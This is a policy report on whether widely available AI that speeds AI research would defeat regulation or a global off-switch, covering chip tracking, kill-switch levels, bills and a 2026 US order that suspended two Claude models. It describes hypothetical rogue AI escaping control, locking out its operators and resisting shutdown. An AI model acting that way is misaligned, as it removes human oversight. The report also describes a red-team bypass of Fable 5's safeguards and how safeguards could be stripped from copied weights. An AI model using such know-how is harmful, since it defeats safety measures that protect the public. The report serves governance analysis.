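# Widely available AI that speeds AI research, and whether regulation or a global off-switch could still be enforced

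## What the problem is and the terms needed to follow it

A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in large data centres, each with tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. A government that wants to regulate this work, or stop it in an emergency, therefore knows which companies to contact and where their computers are. Several researchers in AI governance doubt that this will last. AI models already do part of AI research. If models that are good at it spread to many people and groups, including some with little money and some hidden from governments, AI could keep improving without any authority noticing. A rule or an emergency stop would then constrain the large companies but not AI development as a whole.

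AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026; R&D is research and development). In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, called for regulation that would slow the training of new models. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI in this way, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Some lawmakers want "kill switches" for AI, but it remains unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when. Frazier (2026) calls this gap dangerous in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

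### Models, chips and switches

An AI model consists of its weights, billions of numbers or more that together determine its output for a given input. Training produces the weights. A cluster, which is a group of chips wired to work as one machine, passes huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, whether for one answer or for days of programming, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it. A developer may keep the weights to itself and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch what customers do and cut them off. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to stop uses it dislikes.

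In AI, "compute" means computing power. Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Eight of them would need about a day and a half at full speed to perform 10²¹ FLOP, and longer in practice.

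Researchers keep finding better methods, so the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. This is called algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates of this fall ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over two years, the compute needed would fall to a ninth of its starting level at the low estimate and to 1/3,600 at the high one. This range makes it hard to set a training limit, a legal ceiling on the compute that may be used to train one model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide stop to frontier development.

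*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an off-switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which the world could shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects everywhere. Its purpose is to make a halt possible. A halt is a coordinated stop to frontier development, where "frontier" means at or near the state of the art. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades, but they also allow for levels of off-switch that differ in how long the stop lasts and which activities it covers. Someone can consistently want an off-switch and see no need for a halt today. Between rival states, an off-switch would need verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to the rules.

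NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects emergency overrides at several layers rather than a single kill switch, because AI can run on computing power outside American jurisdiction.

### Why help with research is a special case

Most worries about dangerous AI concern a particular harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A regulator can name such a harm, test models for it, demand safeguards and prepare the likely victims. A research-capable model, one that does enough AI research to noticeably speed up the development of better models, can pass every such test. The danger lies in the next model its holder builds with it, and in the one after that. Nobody can test those models before they exist,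 and existing rules may not cover what they can do.

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. Barnett and Scher argue that a model of no direct use for harm is still dangerous to spread if it can assist AI research, because it lets more actors do frontier development, and a coordinated pause has to include all of them.

Widely available AI that can do AI research also removes a natural obstacle to secret projects, the need to recruit scarce experts. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the people who can advance the frontier plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Authorities could monitor a group that small, and a secret project might reveal itself by recruiting from it. But anyone who copies a research-capable model gets its research skill too. Most AI research today requires both human experts and compute.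 Once models can do the work, Scher writes, only compute is necessary.

Writing on this subject often discusses the intelligence explosion, a scenario I. J. Good introduced in 1966, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same faster, until years of progress fit into months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether this is possible. The enforcement problem exists either way. If governments halted frontier development, the leading systems would stop improving, and a hidden project with a modest speed-up sustained over several years might surpass them.

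Chan and colleagues note that spreading the technology might also help preserve the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. They fear that an actor whose AI far outclassed everyone else's could escape those checks. Keeping research-capable models in a few hands therefore carries a risk that we would miss if we considered only enforcement.

### The argument in six steps

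The case that wide access to research-capable models would defeat enforcement consists of six claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. Enforcement rests on a few visible developers and on large clusters.
2. Research-capable models spread beyond those developers.
3. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it took.
4. A holder with few chips can make real progress towards more capable models.
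5. Authorities have great difficulty finding such holders.
6. Nobody can recall weights that someone has released or copied.

The claims about concentration, running costs and recall are widely accepted, with some qualifications. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. He adds that the number of chips elsewhere is growing. For a hidden project, that number matters more than the share, since one per cent of a very large stock may be enough.

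Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model with the few needed to run it. That comparison holds for a small deployment, but a research workforce needs many copies running at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once models reach expert level and if they take about as much compute to run as today's models. Proportionally, a holder with a ten-thousandth of that compute would have the equivalent of hundreds of researchers, enough for a respectable laboratory, though it would need some of the same chips for experiments.

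Recall fails partly because the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an unreleased model exists in many copies, because training spreads the weights over many chips and saves successive versions. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so a developer that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival state.

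Models spread through open release, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. People can reasonably disagree about whether obtaining a model's file is enough to gain its research ability. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out protocols for severe risks from its models, Google expects faster AI research to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone. If so, someone who steals a model gets only part of what made the owner's research fast and has to rebuild the rest.

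The sharpest disagreement is over what someone with few chips can achieve. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. It found that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which suggests that a tiny laboratory can produce valuable ideas. But the analysis covered only ideas that large developers had already chosen to adopt, and choosing well takes a lot of compute. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on the size of the training run.

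The wider literature on automated research also leaves the question open. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow AI-driven progress: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time even when AI manages them. They call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software advances alone could not produce explosive progress if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but compute is less of an obstacle if researchers can extrapolate from very small experiments. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is the case. Compute limits a holder with few chips more than a frontier developer, because the holder is short of it from the start.

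Whether authorities could detect a hidden cluster of AI chips is also disputed, and depends on the cluster's size. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100-equivalents, but he notes that testing ideas at scale requires more chips, which are easier to detect. A covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the authorities or treaty partners who would forbid it, therefore faces a trade-off between staying small and making progress. It would also need both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored compute, meaning AI chips whose location or use no authority can check. Authorities would only have to deny it one of these.

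A breach has to be discovered while a response can still help. The response window is the time between the discovery and the point after which no response would help. The faster hidden research goes, the shorter this window is likely to be.

### Where the idea comes from

Parts of this argument appeared separately in earlier papers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed a "symmetric international off-switch" that would let countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world in emergencies such as the appearance of rogue AIs. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, contains an early version of the point about copying. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, probably cost millions of dollars, while an open model of the same size ran on rented chips for less than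 $20 an hour. A thief could copy stolen weights across the internet, which nobody can do with centrifuges or uranium ore.

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team brought these topics together in a set of some 400 research questions. They asked what level of AI proliferation would make an off-switch infeasible, and which test should decide that a model must not spread. One candidate test was whether the model would boost AI research fivefold. Another was whether making the model public would leave the world unable to implement an off-switch. They did not say what level of proliferation would make an off-switch infeasible, and the second test can't be applied without knowing that.

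Google, which builds such models, has a related concern. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it warns that a model's ability to do machine-learning research may, if not properly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. It expects that the theft of a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress could have lasting effects on society's capacity to govern AI. For a model that could replace any of Google's own research teams, the framework limits the worst outcome to cases where the holder has adequate computing resources. This leaves open what someone with few chips could do.

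By October 2026, more than two dozen researchers had proposed a ten-year pause during which factories would make only chips that are practical for inference but useless for training new frontier models, Nautilus reports. These chips could still run a model capable of AI research, unless their makers restricted them to approved models.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* is the fullest treatment so far of how governments might lose control. Barnett asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. In the regime he considers, states prohibit training above a compute limit, gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using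 existing models freely, since he thinks these are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

That last phrase has a special meaning in the paper. A model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially aid the development of systems that cause such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it aids the development of such systems.

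A research-capable model can therefore count as catastrophically dangerous even if it cannot hurt anyone. Once one exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and authorities must also control who runs it, even on small clusters. The definition depends heavily on the word "substantially", because models that write most of a developer's code already aid the development of their successors to some degree. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself.

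He describes fifteen pathways in four groups. Failures of hardware governance leave authorities unable to locate chips or to trust the monitoring of them. Erosion of the training limit means that dangerous models become possible below it, or on clusters too small for anyone to watch. One route to this is distributed training, the training of one model across several separate sites joined by ordinary networks. The remaining groups concern dangerous models that already exist and the politics of restraint. Barnett rates how far governments could undo each development:

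| Group | Pathway | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Inability to track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware governance | Inability to track new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Reversible |
| Erosion of the training limit | Distributed training | Difficult |
| Erosion of the training limit | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
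| Erosion of the training limit | New paradigms, and gains from running models longer | Almost impossible |
| Erosion of the training limit | Failure of research restrictions | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release of such a model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release of autonomous models | Almost impossible |
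| Political feasibility | Dependence on AI and public support for it | Difficult |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies | Reversible |
| Political feasibility | Refusal of international verification | Reversible |
| Political feasibility | Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Reversible |
| Political feasibility | Geopolitical changes | Difficult |

Governments could hardly undo knowledge and software, meaning better methods and models that already exist. But chips are physical, so states can in principle find them, and political refusals can end when leaders change their minds.

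Barnett also marks which pathways can cause or worsen which others. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. That development can lead to the model's release, and it makes the failure of research restrictions more serious, because interviews with human scientists reveal little when software does the science. Failed restrictions allow further algorithmic progress, which can produce more dangerous models, so the pathways form a loop when the model can do research.

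The ratings are one author's judgement, not based on a survey or measurement, and they are not entirely consistent. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, yet writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible. He finds no clear "points of no return", thinks governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it, and concludes that they should act early. A sceptic can reply that this reasoning would justify early action at any date, including when the costs are real and the danger is remote. That objection is weaker against the measures he recommends for now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, because they cost less than a halt.

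The *Summary* published in April 2026 by MIRI, Barnett's institute, presents a global halt as the only sufficient response to the present course of AI. Barnett and Scher list the assumptions behind this view that readers may reject, including that states can reach the necessary consensus, that AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) is a hard technical problem, and that defensive technology will often fail against AI-enabled attack. The question of enforcement still matters to readers who reject most of these assumptions, because a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety techniques would need to monitor much the same chips.

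The institute's outlook does affect the standard of success. Someone who expects a single hidden project to cause human extinction must want a regime that catches every project, and by that standard the option to restrain AI may disappear quite soon. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or companies' own reports. A government content to stop the large developers and most of the small ones would keep a workable option for longer.

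## How an off-switch works and what it can reach

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Politicians who ask for an AI "kill switch" want something similar, a quick way to interrupt an AI system that is causing harm. An off-switch for AI development, however, must stop dangerous work wherever it happens and keep it stopped. It would have to act through the same companies, buildings and cables, so this section starts with how to stop a single system.

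### Levels of intervention

An AI system depends on layers of software and equipment, and someone can interrupt it at any of them. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that each layer has one or more owners, the organisations with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. The owner need not be the developer. The times in this table are rough and assume an owner who is willing to act and already knows what to stop.

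| Level | Who can act | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or interface | The company that serves the model | Seconds to minutes | That customer's other work with the model |
| Model host | The developer, or another company that runs the model for customers | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model |
| Cloud | The company that rents out the machines | Minutes to hours | Everything else the tenant runs there |
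| Chip | Whoever operates the machine; outsiders only if the chip has a built-in control | Minutes on site | Other jobs on the same chips |
| Data centre | The site's operator, or officials who can enter it | Minutes to hours | All the site's tenants |
| Power | The site's operator or the electricity company | Minutes, or longer if backup generators take over | The whole site, and its neighbours if the company cuts off a district |
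| Network | Internet providers and the site's operator | Minutes to hours | Other traffic on the same connections |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block his account or internet address and hardly anyone else will notice. If an AI agent (a model that pursues a task by itself with software tools) has escaped from a test environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together, and more bystanders lose service. Before giving an order in an emergency, officials would need to find out a lot: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

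A switch can also fail because the AI system has already tampered with it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. A software command would not stop such a system, so someone would have to cut the power by hand.

Cutting the network may be enough to stop an attack, because the attacker needs a connection to the victim. It would not stop a model that is helping to build its successor inside a data centre, since that work needs no outside connection. Even after a shutdown, the weights stay in storage, and whoever holds them can start the model again when the power returns. A halt meant to last for years therefore needs continuing supervision of the chips as well as an emergency stop.

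*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training, inference, and post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. It also rates the technology behind 35 possible measures. Fifteen face no technological hurdle, including inspecting data centres and restricting what runs inside them. Eight don't have a working prototype, including control through features built into chips, monitoring through software, and restrictions on consumer computers. The tools for controlling large, known sites are therefore mostly ready, but most of those that authorities would need against scattered copies are not. Barnett and colleagues call the ratings preliminary, and the ratings cover only the technology, not whether any government would support a measure.

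### What makes a switch global

Each switch in the table belongs to one company and is located in one country. To combine these into a global off-switch, governments would first have to know where the chips are, because they can't order a data centre to close if they don't know it exists. Barnett and colleagues say that tracking new shipments through manufacturers and distributors needs no new technology, but they expect the task to become harder the longer governments wait.

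Whoever operates a global off-switch would also need authority in every country that has the chips. The US government can order an American company to stop its model everywhere, because customers in Lagos or Paris use computers the company controls. It has no such authority over a Chinese company serving a model from China. It could block its own citizens' access to that model, but the model would keep running.

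An off-switch also requires a decision about who can use it. Rival states each fear stopping while the other continues. If every major power must consent to a halt, any one of them can block it. A single international body could act faster, but states would have to trust it with part of their economies and defence. Hendrycks and colleagues' symmetric off-switch avoids the veto by giving each country power over the others, which it might abuse. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that the world does not yet have the ability to make and enforce an agreement to stop advancing the frontier of AI, and certainly lacks the political will, according to openparliament.ca.

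Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for leaders who act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would deal with the immediate emergency, then impose worldwide controls much like those in *The Closing Window*. The plan would ideally leave personal computers alone, but it could not if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous work had come to need very little compute. The spread of research-capable models would therefore make a global off-switch more intrusive, and so harder to agree to, well before it became technically impossible.

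The same paper suggests a moratorium on making new AI chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories. Rival states could easily check that the ban was being followed, and as a last resort one state might be able to impose it alone. But the ban would leave all existing chips running.

### The order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model worldwide, though by an improvised method. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case,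 write code to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere could access two of the company's models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours, it had withdrawn both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

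The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. House members who wrote to the department on 18 June also considered this a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

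The legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as not an export if the user received no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing controls did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights. The government could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude object code, the version of a program that machines run, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

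On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a week after a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn them. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the change publicly. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

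One letter had stopped a leading model worldwide in an evening. This was possible because Anthropic kept the weights to itself, was subject to American law, and obeyed the order while publicly disputing it. The order concerned foreign nationals, so it did not forbid American staff to use the models to develop their successors. It also did not cover competing models. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown removed very little of the ability that worried the government.

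### The same order with public weights

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, anyone would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived. At one gigabit a second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download. Anthropic could have obeyed the letter by closing its service and deleting the file from its website, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

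Lutnick would also have had less law to rely on. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, not a service built on it. But Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. Export law therefore applies most clearly to weights a company still keeps secret, and perhaps not at all to weights it has published.

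The repair, an improved classifier of 30 June, would also have made no difference to people running their own copies of Fable 5. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 in its safeguards, which included classifiers that Anthropic runs separately alongside the model. Anyone with a copy could have left out the classifiers and trained away the model's own refusals, and so had something close to Mythos 5 from the first day.

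With suitable legal authority, the government could still have told American cloud companies to stop hosting the model and American websites to take down the file. Large businesses would mostly have complied, and the model would have disappeared from most commercial products. That would help a good deal if the fear is that millions of ordinary customers might misuse a model. It would achieve much less against a foreign laboratory or a private group with its own chips, the holders that matter most for hidden AI research.

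### Last resorts

A harder case is a rogue AI, a system that has escaped its operator's control and runs copies of itself on other people's machines. If all the copies are in data centres, Barnett and colleagues think shutting them down is technically fairly simple. If they have spread to personal computers, finding them might be effectively impossible. Authorities could try to slow the spread through strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites, since a rogue system would need these services to rent machines and earn money.

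Beyond that, the paper lists measures only as subjects for further research: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons on a very large scale. It is unclear whether any of them would work, and they would do terrible harm even if they did. A power cut that reached every home computer would also reach hospitals, water pumps and telephones. Copies of the AI in other countries would survive unless those countries did the same, and copies in the country that cut its power might start again once the power came back.

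A government might accept the harm last-resort measures cause if everyone could see a catastrophe happening, but it would be very unlikely to do so to stop a few hidden groups from doing AI research that had not yet hurt anybody. Such measures therefore offer almost no help with the slow spread of models that can do AI research, and a government that waited until the measures seemed justified would probably act too late.

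### Kill-switch bills and orders

Lawmakers have written their proposals mainly for models that companies host. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others as a hosted service or in a similar way, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

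These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to CyberScoop. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and concealment from monitoring. The company would have to preserve the weights, and officials would check that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

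The bill would cover some copies that the developer does not host, because it would also apply to a cloud company that earned $500 million by selling access to somebody else's model. It would not cover a laboratory or criminal group that runs downloaded weights only for its own use. On a plain reading, it also would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the models most capable of research may first appear among these. Officials would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so they might extend the coverage somewhat.

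A more basic limit is that the bill's list of incidents doesn't include anything done by a model that obediently speeds up AI research. The bill also excludes whatever happens during structured testing, which could cause disputes when an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's systems. The bill makes sense as a response to rogue systems in commercial service. Lieu argued for it in August by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But it would not give the government the means to halt AI development.

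Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

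A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer unless it has built in a control that the holder cannot remove. One idea is to make the model run only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues list this among the measures that have no working prototype.

Feldgoise and colleagues also point to kill-switch legislation that Representative Tom Kean has introduced in the House, and to an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state rule could affect the models they host worldwide, but it could not recall weights that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

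Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, the day before Kennedy's attempt, senators expected no movement on any of the three AI bills then under discussion: Kennedy's, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals. Voters seem more willing than Congress to go further. Frazier cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

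### Who should hold the switch

Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, and Lieu would let a cabinet secretary order its use. A company knows its own systems and can act within minutes, but it loses money every hour a product is off. A government does not lose that money, but it may use the power for other purposes.

The June order gave critics reason to worry about abuse. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other similarly capable models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. None of this proves a bad motive. David Sacks, a former White House AI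 adviser, described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. But outsiders had no published standard for judging between the two accounts.

Both sides of the kill-switch debate can cite this episode. Lieu complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and presents his bill as the remedy. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that such decisions follow a third-party assessment. Rules of this kind would make abuse easier to see and challenge, but would not rule it out, because a law flexible enough for unforeseen emergencies also leaves officials room for bad decisions.

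The order may have been a false alarm. Sacks spoke of a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable, but Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. Even if the shutdown was a mistake, it lasted less than three weeks, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken release of weights. That is a reason to tolerate some false alarms, but a weaker one if they become frequent, because officials may then hesitate when the alarm is real. Measures short of a shutdown help, and the House bill mentions slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to an earlier version.

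Dependence on AI services makes every shutdown more disruptive. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, which the order did not cover. A hospital or bank that had built its work around a single model would have fared worse. A halt to frontier development need not interrupt such services. But if the model that serves customers can also do AI research, authorities would have to separate the two uses. They can ask this of a company that hosts the model, but not of everyone who holds a copy.

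Using the switch can also weaken it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a frontier model can become unavailable with almost no notice, and advised them either to use open models that they can own or to avoid the newest systems. A business that chooses an open model for this reason moves its work to a system that the government cannot switch off.

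## Which models can speed AI research and how they spread

Businesses that switch to open models for fear of a shutdown put their work out of the government's reach. For most of that work, such as sorting invoices or answering customers, this hardly affects the enforcement of limits on AI development, but it matters if the models can also help build better ones. Most of the evidence on that ability comes from companies describing their own closed models, and very little concerns models that anyone can download.

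### What models do in a laboratory

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, though only about tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score.

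In another experiment that Anthropic ran and reported itself, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

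Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

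Kirgis and colleagues reported less encouraging results in an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the models have improved since. But the two cases do show that agents can do competent engineering without producing research that specialists accept.

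Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's own AI research Claude performs. It rates tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

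These figures are self-reported too. Anthropic worked them out from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that devised the index's scale, has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, which would make it easier to track the share that AI performs. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

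OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

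### How much faster progress has become

A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI without improving its models any faster if that work was not the bottleneck. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research in practice, and propose tracking other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. Georgetown researchers argue in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

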